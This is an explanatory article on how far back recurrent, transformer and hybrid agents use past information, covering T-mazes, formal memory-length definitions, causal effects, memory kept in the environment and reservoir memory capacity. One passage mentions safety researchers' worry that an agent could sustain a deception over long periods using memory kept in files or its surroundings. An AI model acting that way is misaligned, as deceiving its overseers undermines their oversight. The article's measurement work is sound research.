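# How Far Back in Time Recurrent and Transformer Agents Use Information, and How This Is Measured

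## How an agent carries information from the past

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. The observation may be a camera image or a page of text, and the action may be a motor command or a line of code. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into an action. Here, the policy is a neural network whose parameters come from training. An episode is a single run from start to finish, such as one game or one trip through a maze. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the environment also returns a number called the reward after each action, and training adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward.

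An agent's current observation usually leaves out something relevant, a condition called partial observability, so the agent needs to use what it saw earlier to act well. The standard mathematical model of this condition is the partially observable Markov decision process. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) write the policy for such a process as $\pi(a_t \mid h_{1:t})$, the probability of each action $a$ at step $t$ given the history $h$ of all observations so far and all earlier actions. The lag is the number of steps between a past observation and the action it affects. Researchers measure how large this lag gets in a trained agent in several ways, and the results do not always agree.

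### The T-maze

The usual example of partial observability is the T-maze, which came into machine learning from neuroscience. In 2001, Bakker built a version for learning agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a "road sign" indicates whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the far end. The agent observes three binary digits, which are 011 or 110 at the sign, 101 in the corridor, and 010 at the junction. The observation at the junction is the same whether the goal is north or south. The correct turn earns a reward of 4, the wrong turn earns −0.1, and either ends the episode. In a corridor of length $N$, an agent that wastes no moves must carry one bit of information across $N$ steps.

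A policy without memory can only guess which way to turn. In the "passive" T-maze of Ni and colleagues, where a perfect run is worth 1, the best such policy averages 0.5. Giving the policy a fixed window of recent observations helps only while the cue is still inside the window. Memory is unnecessary if the cue stays visible all the way down the corridor, as it does in the fully observable version described in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025). *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, an explainer on the website of the research institute Mila, illustrates the difference with two people opening safes. Alice has to remember a passcode she set a month ago, while Bob needs no memory because his key has been in plain sight since he picked it up.

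Even when a task requires information to survive a delay, the agent need not store it internally. An agent that can move can store a cue in its own position, for example by keeping to one side, and later recover the cue from its current surroundings. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, checked whether policies encoded a cue in the pose of simulated robots that saw the cue, waited, and then grasped and placed an object. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) prevented this strategy in a T-maze by teleporting the player to a "limbo" where it could not move until the delay was over. The environment can also hold information. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained simple agents to find a goal on a grid. Agents with 16 weights per action that could see the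 shortest path marked on the ground collected more reward than agents with 64 weights per action that could not.

### Recurrent networks: one state, rewritten at every step

When the information is stored inside the agent, its form depends on the type of network. A recurrent network carries a fixed-length list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. At each step it combines the new observation $o_t$ with the previous vector $h_{t-1}$ into a new vector $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$, computes the action from $h_t$, and discards $h_{t-1}$. The hidden vector is therefore the agent's entire state, meaning everything it carries from one step to the next.

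Recurrent architectures differ in the function $f$. The simplest kind uses

$$h_t = \tanh(W o_t + U h_{t-1} + b),$$

where $W$ and $U$ are tables of learned weights, $b$ is a list of learned constants and $\tanh$ squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Every step multiplies the old content by $U$ and squeezes it again, so the trace of the road sign tends to fade on the way down the corridor. Learning suffers from the same repetition. Training has to send an error signal backwards from the junction to the sign, and repeated multiplication makes that signal shrink towards nothing or blow up.

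Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks address this problem by adding memory cells whose content passes from step to step without decaying. Access to the cells is controlled by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply whatever passes through. An input gate admits new content, a forget gate clears the cell, and an output gate releases the content to the rest of the network. In Bakker's experiments, the LSTM agents learned the T-maze in all ten runs at every corridor length up to 50, much longer than the simple recurrent network could handle.

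The gated recurrent unit (GRU) does a similar job with less machinery:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t.$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate for the new content, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The network computes the update gate $z_t$ from the current observation and the previous state, and the gate sets how much of the old content the candidate replaces. A GRU that solves the T-maze could open the gate for some element at the sign and keep it nearly shut in the corridor. If the gate stays at 0.1, about half a percent of the original value ($0.9^{50}$) survives 50 corridor steps by this route, compared with about 60 percent if it stays at 0.01.

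State-space models drop the squeezing function from the update. In the linear recurrent unit, a simple example, $h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + B o_t$, where $B$ is a matrix of weights and $\Lambda$ multiplies each element of the state by its own fixed factor of magnitude below 1. An observation from $k$ steps ago therefore contributes $\Lambda^k B o_{t-k}$ to the present state. This contribution shrinks geometrically with $k$, at a rate that does not depend on what was observed. Later models such as *Mamba* (2023) make the update depend on the input, so the network can keep relevant information and filter out the rest.

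All of these networks compress and overwrite stored information, and they have to select what to keep before it is requested. In *When Less Memory Helps*, Park and Yang (2026) compare this to driving to work past dozens of cars and then being asked how many were red. A driver who knew the question beforehand could have counted. Park and Yang trained a small RWKV-7, a type of recurrent network, to look up entries in lists of random key–value pairs. With 1,024 pairs, it recalled 95 percent of the entries whose keys were announced in advance and 7.5 percent of the others.

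### Transformers: a growing store, read by attention

A transformer avoids the early commitment by keeping a record of every step. From each observation it computes a vector called a key and another called a value, and adds both to a store, the key–value cache. Earlier entries stay as they were. To choose an action, it computes a third vector from the current step, the query $q$, and compares it with every stored key $k_i$. The comparison gives each past step a weight

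$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1, and the transformer reads out the average of the stored values under those weights. This operation is attention. At the T-maze junction a trained transformer can put nearly all the weight on the entry from the first step, and that entry is as fresh after 1,000 steps as after ten. Ni and colleagues found just this kind of advantage in 2023: their transformer agents solved T-mazes that required a memory of 1,500 steps, while their LSTM agents began to fail at 250.

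*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of a small transformer agent's store at 6 kilobytes per step, which comes to about 5 gigabytes after a day of ten decisions per second. Each decision also takes longer as the store grows, because there are more entries to compare. Designers therefore often limit the store to a window of recent steps. An architecture's context length is the longest stretch of history it lets the policy read. A single-layer agent with a 40-step window can read the 40 most recent observations in full and nothing older. Stacking layers makes this cutoff somewhat less sharp. Transformer-XL, which *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as looking back over a long window with a fixed amount of computation per step, caches the results of earlier computation, and those results can contain traces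 of still older steps.

Many current designs combine the two kinds of memory. Wang, Xue and colleagues propose an agent that attends to the records in its current segment (at most 32) and compresses everything earlier into a summary of four vectors, so its state stays at about 250 kilobytes however long it runs. Language models such as Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 contain both attention and a fixed-size recurrent state. The word "state" can cover all these cases, which helps with measurement. As Park and Yang point out, a transformer fits the recurrent formula if its state includes the whole cache.

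### Derivatives, probes and interventions

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes very slightly. If raising one digit of the road sign by 0.001 raises the policy's score for "turn north" by 0.002, the derivative is 2. Software for training neural networks automatically computes the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and the table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. Computed for observations at different lags, the Jacobian shows how sensitive the present action is to each moment of the past. It describes only tiny changes, and a large change, such as swapping one sign for the other, may have a quite different effect.

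A linear probe, introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), tests what information a network's internal state contains. In the T-maze, an experimenter would record the agent's state at the junction over many episodes, label each record "north" or "south" according to the sign, and fit a weighted sum of the state's numbers that predicts the label. If the weighted sum also predicts the label on new episodes, the state still contains the cue, but this doesn't show that the cue causes the agent's turn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts with 94 percent accuracy whether a statement given to the language model Llama-3-8B is true, and notes that a model's later layers can still produce a false answer. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network learned to store the information. In *Does Learning Recurrent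 Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026), Wang, He and Jin left the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it, and the agents could still recall observations from hundreds of steps earlier.

The probe finds a correlation between the state and the cue. To test whether the stored cue changes the action, researchers have to alter the memory, keep everything else fixed, and see what the agent does. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 to answer only in a certain language, then erased either the attention cache or the recurrent state before asking a question in another language. With only the attention cache left, the models could name the language they had been told to use, but they used it only about 1 percent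 of the time. With only the recurrent state left, they kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy at following the instruction. Erasing one memory puts a model in a condition it never met in training, which could itself cause failures. To address this, the researchers also paired the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from another, and found that the facts in the answers came from the first text and the language from the second.

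### Why the trained agent needs measuring

An agent's architecture and task are not enough to determine how far back it uses information. The architecture sets an upper limit on what the policy could use. For a recurrent network that limit is, in principle, infinite, yet the LSTM agents above failed at 250 steps. The task shows what a good policy should use, but trained agents sometimes use less and sometimes more.

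Some agents use more information from the past than they need. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the current observation is practically sufficient. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, computed the average lag of the inputs to which trained agents were sensitive. The average was about 2 steps for a GRU and about 10 for an LSTM, though both balanced the pole almost perfectly. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, found a similar pattern in small video games where the current screen showed everything relevant. The agents' estimates of future reward were still sensitive to screens from the first two-thirds of the episode. Other networks use their memory in unintended ways. When Park and Yang told a large RWKV-7 language model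 to remember a certain person in a list of short biographies, its recall of that person rose by 46 percentage points, but telling it to *ignore* the person also raised recall, by 35 points.

The most direct practical use of a measurement on the trained agent is choosing a context length. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested this on Copy-k, a task where the agent must output the observation from exactly $k$ steps ago. For $k = 10$, measurements on a small network suggested a window of 18 steps. A larger network restricted to that window scored 0.98 out of 1. With half the window it scored 0.05, as expected, because nine steps cannot include an observation from ten steps back.

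Measuring how far back an agent uses information also helps explain its failures. The game-playing agents of Wang, He and colleagues could make mistakes long after a single corrupted observation, because the recurrent state carried the effects of that observation forward. The cause would not be visible on the screen at the moment of the mistake.

The last use concerns what an agent could do over long periods, such as pursuing a task for days or, as some safety researchers worry, keeping up a deception. An agent can act at step 10,000 on something it saw at step 10 only if a trace of it survives. That trace may be in the agent's state, in a file the agent wrote or in a mark it left in its surroundings, so a short memory inside the network does not by itself rule out such behaviour. It also matters which length was measured, because "memory horizon" can mean how far back the architecture lets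 the agent use information, how far back the state retains it, how far back the action depends on it or how far back the task requires it.

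## Four lengths that are all called the memory horizon

Authors have used "the agent's memory" for four different lengths. The pole-balancing LSTM agent can in principle use inputs from its whole episode, and its hidden vector retains some information about part of that episode. Its next push depends on inputs from about ten steps back on average, and the task requires almost nothing beyond the current observation.

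The context length is how much history the architecture lets the policy read. The retained horizon is the largest lag at which an observer could recover a past observation from the agent's state. The used horizon is the largest lag at which changing a past observation changes the agent's action when all later observations stay the same. The required horizon is the shortest history that lets a policy do the task as well as it could with the full history. The architecture determines the context length, and the rules of the task determine the required horizon. The retained and used horizons depend on the particular trained network, so measuring them requires experiments on that network.

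Context length and required horizon are numbers of observations, including the present one, whereas a lag is a number of steps back. A cue from 100 steps ago has a lag of 100, so a policy needs a history of 101 observations to include it.

Researchers disagree even about the context length. Ni and colleagues treat it as infinite for recurrent policies, since the hidden vector can carry a trace of any earlier step. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, count only the steps that the agent can process at once, which gives a recurrent network a context length of 1. They call memory short-term when the remembered event lies inside the context and long-term when it lies outside. By this usage, an LSTM that remembers the road sign for ten steps has long-term memory, while a transformer that remembers it for 1,000 steps inside a 1,500-step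 window has short-term memory. The distinction helps in designing tests of whether a transformer carries anything beyond its window. In such a test, the window has to be shorter than the gap between the event and its recall, because otherwise attention can look the event up. The infinite value is more natural when asking what a policy could use at all.

### Lengths of a policy and lengths of a task

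Ni and colleagues gave the most complete set of formal definitions. Write $h_{t-n+1:t}$ for the last $n$ observations together with the actions taken between them. The policy context length $l_{\text{ctx}}(\pi)$ is the number of recent observations that the policy $\pi$ takes as input. The policy memory length $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi)$ is the smallest $n$ for which

$$a_t \perp h_{t-l_{\text{ctx}}(\pi)+1:t} \mid h_{t-n+1:t},$$

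where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Once the last $n$ observations and actions are known, in other words, the rest of the context gives no further information about the action.

The policy memory length is usually the used horizon plus one, but this relation can fail when observations repeat each other. Suppose a policy takes its cue from the screen of five steps ago, although the same cue is always still visible on the present screen. The old screen adds no information about the action, so the policy memory length is 1. But editing only the old screen still changes the action, so the used horizon is 5.

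Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, had earlier turned the idea of conditional independence into a measurement. For each lag $i$ they estimate

$$M_i = I(A_t; Z_{t-i} \mid X_t, Z_{t-i+1:t-1}),$$

the number of bits that step $i$ back (its observation, action and reward, written $Z_{t-i}$) adds about the present action $A_t$ to someone who already knows the present observation $X_t$ and all the steps in between. The sum of these terms from $M_1$ on is a lower bound on the logarithm of the number of distinct memory states that any agent with this behaviour must have. Dann and colleagues recorded 10,000 games from each of 49 Atari policies, all of which read the last four frames, and found that the use of the older frames differed sharply from game to game. The method only watches, so it needs no access to the network, but it misses the influence of an old screen that duplicates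 a newer one.

Three more lengths in the scheme of Ni and colleagues describe the task, or the policy and the task together. The reward memory length $m_{\text{reward}}$ is the smallest $n$ for which the last $n$ observations predict the expected reward as well as the full history does:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid a_t, h_{t-n+1:t}] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid a_t, h_{1:t}] \quad \text{for every step, history and action}.$$

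The transition memory length $m_{\text{transit}}$ is defined the same way for the next observation. It is the smallest $n$ for which older history does not help predict the next observation, given the last $n$ observations and the actions. The value memory length $l_{\text{value}}(\pi)$ is the smallest $n$ for which the last $n$ observations give the same value as the full history. The value $Q^\pi(h_{1:t}, a_t)$ is the total future reward expected after taking action $a_t$ and then following $\pi$.

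Their theorem concerns an optimal policy $\pi^*$, chosen to have the shortest policy memory length of all optimal policies:

$$l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \le l_{\text{value}}(\pi^*) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}}).$$

The quantity on the left is the required horizon. The proof of the left inequality is by contradiction. If $\pi^*$ needed a longer history than its values do, a second policy could compute those values from the shorter history and always take the action with the highest value. This policy would do at least as well as $\pi^*$ with less memory, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ has the shortest memory of any optimal policy.

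For the right inequality, a value is a sum of expected rewards, so computing it requires the history that rewards, observations and the policy's later actions depend on. Those later actions depend on at most $l_{\text{mem}} - 1$ of the observations available at step $t$, because at least one observation in their window arrives after $t$. So $l_{\text{value}}$ is at most the largest of $m_{\text{reward}}$, $m_{\text{transit}}$ and $l_{\text{mem}} - 1$. If $l_{\text{mem}} - 1$ were larger than the other two, the left inequality would give $l_{\text{mem}} \le l_{\text{mem}} - 1$, which is impossible. Therefore $l_{\text{value}}$ is at most the larger of $m_{\text{reward}}$ and $m_{\text{transit}}$.

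The theorem is useful because the lengths on its right-hand side come from the rules of the environment and can be computed without first finding an optimal policy. Computing them by brute force takes time that grows exponentially with episode length, so Ni and colleagues estimated them by hand for existing benchmarks.

### Repeat First

The bound can be very loose. Repeat First, a card task from the POPGym test suite, rewards the agent at every step for repeating the first card it saw. Episodes can last 831 steps. The reward at the last step depends on the first card, so the reward memory length is the whole episode. The theorem therefore allows a required horizon of up to 831, but Ni and colleagues put the policy memory length at 2.

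A history of length 2 is enough because it includes the agent's previous action. The agent names the card in front of it on the first step, then copies its previous action on every later step. Because the first action was correct, each copy is also correct, and the agent never has to look back at the first card.

This solution is fragile. If the agent makes one random mistake, it copies the wrong answer until the episode ends, because its two-step window contains no information that could correct it. An agent that still remembered the first card would recover at the next step. Agents often take random actions during training to explore, so the short solution is optimal for a finished policy but poor for one that is still learning.

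A similar gap exists in some tasks that give all reward at the end. Suppose the final reward is the sum of scores for each step, each score depends only on that step's observation and action, and the next observation depends only on the current step. The reward memory length is then the whole episode, but some optimal policy needs only the current observation. Long episodes or delayed rewards are therefore poor evidence that a benchmark tests memory.

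### Information used now and information held for later

None of these lengths measures how much an agent has to remember, a limitation that Ni and colleagues acknowledge. An agent with a required horizon of 101 could need to remember one bit from a road sign or 101 complete camera images. Li and colleagues instead count the bits an agent must carry at each moment to reproduce a given expert's behaviour.

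In the main example, a cue specifies which side of an object a robot arm should grasp and which of two slots the object goes in. The arm waits, grasps, waits again and places the object. During the first wait, the right action is to keep waiting whatever the cue was, so the present action requires 0 bits of memory. But an arm that discarded the cue then would fail at the grasp. The arm has to hold 2 bits until the grasp, 1 bit between grasp and placement, and 0 bits afterwards.

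The formal version rests on deciding which histories a memory may treat as the same. Li and colleagues call two histories compatible if they end in the same observation, call for the same behaviour now, and remain compatible after every continuation that could follow both of them. If compatibility is transitive (whenever A is compatible with B and B with C, A is compatible with C), the histories fall into classes $\Gamma_t$, and the smallest possible memory at step $t$ is

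$$R_t = H(\Gamma_t \mid O_t) \ge H(G_t \mid O_t).$$

Here $H(\cdot \mid O_t)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains after the present observation, and $G_t$ groups situations only by the behaviour they require now. Li and colleagues call the difference between the two sides anticipatory memory. In the example, it is 2 bits during the first wait and 1 bit during the second.

The phrase "every continuation that could follow both" matters because the agent may observe the same information again. If a display shows the slot a second time before the placement, the arm does not need to remember it. In a toy version of this case built by Li and colleagues, the agent needs to remember 1 bit before the first decision and 0 bits after it. A memory trained to predict future actions without seeing the intervening observations kept 2.06 bits before the decision and 1.29 bits after it.

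Compatibility is not always transitive. Suppose three histories, A, B and C, are equally likely. A and C can lead to the same next observation but then call for different actions, so they need separate memory states. B always leads to an observation that A and C never lead to, so it can share a state with either. The memory with the lowest entropy has two states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and its entropy is 0.918 bits. Li and colleagues can compute such minima exactly only for small problems.

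Trained policies can come close to the minimum memory a task requires. To measure memory, Li and colleagues let the policy carry only one of 16 codes from each step to the next. In one set of 32 runs, with extra training on predicting the later grasp and placement, the codes held 2.03 to 2.09 bits before the grasp and 1.00 after it. On another task, the policies kept far more than they needed. They saw a context of two or three bits, followed by a question about one of those bits. Once the question appeared, about 1 bit was enough, but the policies still carried an average of 1.91 bits for two-bit contexts and 2.69 for three-bit contexts. The question came only at the last step, so training could reward forgetting only at that step.

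A measurement of the used horizon depends on when it is taken. During the first wait, no change to the cue would alter the arm's action, so a measurement there would give a used horizon of 0 even though the arm is holding 2 bits. An agent's used horizon therefore has to be the maximum over all the steps at which it acts.

### Four small agents

Four agents simple enough to work out by hand show how far the lengths can diverge.

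The leaky agent has the state $h(t) = 0.9\,h(t-1) + x(t)$, where $x(t)$ is the present observation, and it outputs $h(t)$. Writing out the recursion gives

$$h(t) = x(t) + 0.9\,x(t-1) + 0.81\,x(t-2) + \dots$$

An input from $k$ steps ago contributes $0.9^k$ of its size. This factor never reaches zero, so the used horizon is infinite without a cut-off. With a cut-off at 1 percent, it is 43 steps. The retained horizon depends on the inputs. If one pulse arrives and only zeros follow, an observer who knows when it arrived can recover it at any lag by dividing $h$ by $0.9^k$. If random inputs arrive at every step, the observer cannot exactly recover even the latest one, because $h$ combines them all into a single number. Yet an input from ten steps ago still changes the output by 35 percent of its size.

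The latch agent updates its state by $h(t) = \tanh(2h(t-1) + 3x(t))$, starting from $h = 0$. It receives a cue of +1 or −1, followed by zeros for 100 steps. Its task is to report the cue at the end, and it acts on the sign of $h$. The cue moves the state to about ±0.995, and the state then settles near ±0.96 and stays there as long as the zeros continue. The retained and used horizons are both 100, the full delay, and the required horizon is 101 observations.

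The hoarding agent stores its last 50 observations but acts only on the present one, so its retained horizon is 49 and its used horizon is 0. A transformer with a 50-step window would be such an agent if its output depended only on the newest entry.

The wall-following agent works in a corridor wide enough for two lanes. At the entrance it sees a cue for left or right, steps into the matching lane, and then acts only on its observed position. At the far end, 100 steps later, it turns towards the wall beside it. It carries no information from one step to the next, so its context length is 1 and its retained and used horizons are both 0. The task's required horizon is also 1 observation, provided that changing lanes carries no penalty. In a corridor with one lane, it would be 101.

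| Agent | Context length (observations) | Retained horizon (lag) | Used horizon (lag) | Required horizon (observations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | unlimited | depends on the inputs | unlimited; 43 with a 1 percent cut-off | undefined without a task |
| Latch | unlimited | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| Hoarding | 50 | 49 | 0 | undefined without a task |
| Wall-following | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Direct effect and total effect

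The zeros in the last row look wrong at first, because the cue plainly decides which way the wall-following agent turns 100 steps later. The used horizon leaves this influence out on purpose, since it counts only effects that remain when the later observations stay fixed. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, supplies the vocabulary. The total effect of $X$ on $Y$ is the change in $Y$ when an experimenter sets $X$ to a new value and lets everything else follow. The controlled direct effect is the change in $Y$ when the experimenter also holds the variables in between, $Z$, at some chosen value $z$:

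$$\text{CDE}_z = \mathbb{E}[Y_{xz}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*z}],$$

where $x$ and $x^*$ are the two values of $X$.

Let $X$ be the cue, $Z$ everything the agent sees afterwards, and $Y$ the final turn, with 1 for right and 0 for left. If the experimenter changes the cue from left to right and lets the episode continue normally, the agent walks along the other wall and turns right, so the total effect is 1. If the experimenter changes the cue but feeds the agent the recorded views from the left-hand lane, it still turns left, so the direct effect is 0. For the latch agent the two effects are equal, because its actions don't change the zeros it receives.

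The measured direct effect of an old observation can depend on the values at which the experimenter holds the later ones. Pearl notes that these values make no difference in linear systems. The leaky agent is linear, so the effect of an old input is $0.9^k$ of its size whatever came after. The latch agent is nonlinear. If the later observations are all zeros, the first cue decides the action. If one of them is −1, the state becomes negative whether the first cue was +1 or −1, and the direct effect vanishes. Similarly, in the T-maze, the road sign affects the turn only when the present view is the junction. A lag should therefore count towards the used horizon if the direct effect is nonzero for at least one sequence of later observations that can occur.

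Pearl also defines a natural direct effect, which holds the intermediate variables at the values they would have taken without the change. His example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin without treatment, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated from the same starting point. A simulator removes this difficulty because it can restart an agent from an identical state with identical random numbers.

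In Repeat First, the agent's own actions are among the intermediate variables. If an experimenter changes the first card and lets the agent act freely, the total effect lasts for all 831 steps, but if the experimenter replays the original actions as input, the change has no direct effect on later answers.

### Memory kept in the world

Researchers have long built agents that store information outside themselves. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave an agent extra actions that set or clear a bit, and included that bit in its next observation. In one task, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot see whether it is loaded. A policy that reacts only to its current input can solve this task with one external bit. It sets the bit when it unloads, clears it when it loads, and drives in the direction the bit indicates. They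 called this "stigmergy", a term from the study of insects whose work on their surroundings prompts their further work.

Agents also find such solutions on their own. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents to reproduce a time interval. The agent fixes its gaze on a cross, a "Ready" cue flashes, and a "Set" cue flashes between 10 and 100 frames later. The agent must then wait the same number of frames before looking at a target. An LSTM agent learned this almost perfectly, and its memory cells acted as a kind of clock. Their activity rose between the two cues and fell back while the agent reproduced the interval.

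A purely feedforward agent, which has no internal state, also learned the task. After the "Ready" cue, it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so where it was looking when "Set" appeared showed how much time had passed. It then followed a second path to the target. Its timing was less precise than the LSTM's and generalized less well to intervals it had not trained on. Although its context length was 1, the time at which it looked at the target depended on a flash up to 200 frames earlier. Deverett and colleagues found the agent's method by analysing its gaze paths; the method was not clear from the activity of its hidden units.

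Li and colleagues found that one of their robot policies also held part of its memory in the arm's posture. The arm carried the object along a slightly different path depending on which slot it had to remember, and the gap between the paths grew from 0.04 to 2.07 centimetres along the way. Measuring only the policy's internal representation would have missed this part of the memory.

Martin and colleagues have since formalized such cases. They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that a particular other observation came earlier, as a folded page guarantees that its reader once saw the page unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from the history without making the next observation harder to predict. For the wall-following agent, the view from the left-hand lane is an artifact of the "left" cue. It would no longer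 be one if the agent sometimes changed lanes by accident, because the view would not guarantee that the cue had appeared.

To measure how much memory an agent has moved into its environment, they compare the environment with an otherwise identical copy without artifacts. If agents of the same design need more internal capacity in the copy to reach the same performance, the difference is an upper bound on the memory that the environment supplied. In their clearest result, marks on the ground showed the shortest path to the goal. These marks gave the agent directions to the goal and were hardly a record of what it had done. In a further experiment, the path formed as the agent moved, which is closer to memory in the ordinary sense, and the agents again needed less internal capacity.

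Narrowing the wall-following agent's corridor to one lane allows the same comparison. The task and cue don't change, but the agent must now carry one bit in its internal state for 100 steps.

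## Memory capacity: how much a state can hold

The agent in the one-lane corridor only has to store one bit. Most recurrent networks can hold far more, and in 2002 Jaeger proposed a way to measure how much. The measure was originally for echo state networks, recurrent networks whose internal weights keep their random starting values. Training adjusts only the readout, a weighted sum of the hidden units. Researchers in reservoir computing, the field that studies such networks, have used the measure to compare network designs ever since.

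To find a network's memory capacity, an experimenter feeds it independent random numbers $z_t$, so that no input gives a clue about any other. For each lag $\tau$, the experimenter then finds the weighted sum of the state $\mathbf{x}_t$ that comes closest to the input from $\tau$ steps earlier. The capacity at that lag is the share of the input's variance that this sum recovers. In the notation of Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of recurrent networks*,

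$$\text{MC}_\tau = 1 - \frac{\min_{\mathbf{W}} \mathbb{E}\left[(z_{t-\tau} - \mathbf{W}^\top \mathbf{x}_t)^2\right]}{\text{Var}(z_t)}.$$

The share is 1 if the readout reproduces the old input exactly, and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. The network's memory capacity is the sum of these shares over all lags, including lag 0.

### Why the total lies between 1 and N

For a network of $N$ units with independent inputs, the standard bounds on total memory capacity are 1 and $N$. The upper bound holds because independent inputs behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1, and $N$ units span a space of at most $N$ dimensions. The capacity at each lag is the squared length of one vector's projection onto that space, and these squared lengths add up to at most $N$, however many inputs there are. A total of 1 means that the state can hold one past input or one fixed mixture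 of inputs.

Linear networks almost always reach the upper bound. Let $A$ be the matrix of weights between the units and $\mathbf{C}$ the list of weights from the input, so that $\mathbf{x}_t = A\mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \mathbf{C}z_t$. An input from $\tau$ steps ago then contributes $A^\tau \mathbf{C} z_{t-\tau}$ to the present state, and the capacity at that lag works out as

$$\text{MC}_\tau = \mathbf{C}^\top (A^\tau)^\top G^{-1} A^\tau \mathbf{C}, \qquad G = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} A^j \mathbf{C}\mathbf{C}^\top (A^j)^\top.$$

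Summing the capacities over all lags gives the trace of $G^{-1}G$, because the terms multiplying $G^{-1}$ add up to $G$. Since $G^{-1}G$ is the $N \times N$ identity matrix, the total capacity is $N$.

The only requirement is that $G$ has an inverse, which it does if none of the vectors $\mathbf{C}, A\mathbf{C}, \dots, A^{N-1}\mathbf{C}$ is a linear combination of the others. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability 1, because violating it would take an exact coincidence. The total for a linear network with such weights therefore equals its number of units. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) proved in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* that when the vectors are not all independent, the total equals the number that are linearly independent.

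### The four agents again

The leaky agent has one unit and keeps 0.9 of its state at each step. The variance of its state is $1/(1 - 0.81) = 1/0.19$ times the input variance, and the input from $k$ steps ago contributes $0.81^k$ times the input variance. The share at lag $k$ is therefore $0.19 \times 0.81^k$, and the shares add up to 1. If the agent kept only 0.5 of its state, the share would be $0.75 \times 0.25^k$, and the shares would still add up to 1. The two agents therefore have the same memory capacity, and only the curve of shares over lags shows how they differ. The average lag, weighted by these shares, is 4.3 steps for the first agent and 0.3 for the second.

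| Agent | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 5 | Lag 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky, keeps 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.066 | 0.023 | 1 |
| Leaky, keeps 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Hoarding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Latch | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.999 |

The hoarding agent scores 50, one point for each observation it stores, although it never acts on the old ones. Memory capacity therefore does not measure how much of the stored information an agent uses.

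The latch agent shows the opposite problem. If its inputs are random values of +1 and −1, each new input contributes 3 or −3 inside the tanh of its update, while the old state contributes a value between −2 and 2. Each new input therefore determines the state's sign, and almost all the memory capacity is at lag 0. In the agent's own task, however, only zeros follow the cue, and a readout could recover the cue perfectly after 100 steps.

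Weaker random inputs would not reveal this memory either. They would be too small to flip the state, which would stay near 0.96 or −0.96, and each small disturbance would shrink by about five-sixths at every step. The theory of memory capacity assumes that a network eventually loses all trace of its starting state (the echo state property), whereas a latch is useful because it keeps its state through a run of zeros.

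### Published figures that contradict the theory

Many studies have reported capacities for linear networks that differ from $N$, and some have recommended network designs based on those results. Ballarin and colleagues trace the discrepancy entirely to numerical errors, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

Simulations overestimate memory capacity because a readout with $N$ adjustable weights, fitted to a run of $T$ steps, matches some of the old inputs by chance. This adds roughly $N/(T - \tau)$ to the estimate at each long lag $\tau$, where the true value is close to zero. These small errors add up when the estimates are summed over all lags. For 100 units, 10,000 steps and lags up to 500, the formula gives an excess of about 5 over the true total of 100. With 1,000 steps, the excess is about 69.

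Computing the capacity directly from the weights tends to underestimate it. In a ring of 100 units where each unit passes 0.9 of its value to the next, the capacity is almost exactly 1 at each lag from 0 to 99. But an input from 99 steps ago survives at only 0.003 percent of its original size, so the readout has to magnify it about 34,000 times. In most random networks the faintest traces are far weaker, because the vectors $A^j\mathbf{C}$ lie mostly along a few directions. Standard software works to about 16 significant digits, so it treats the faintest directions as zero.

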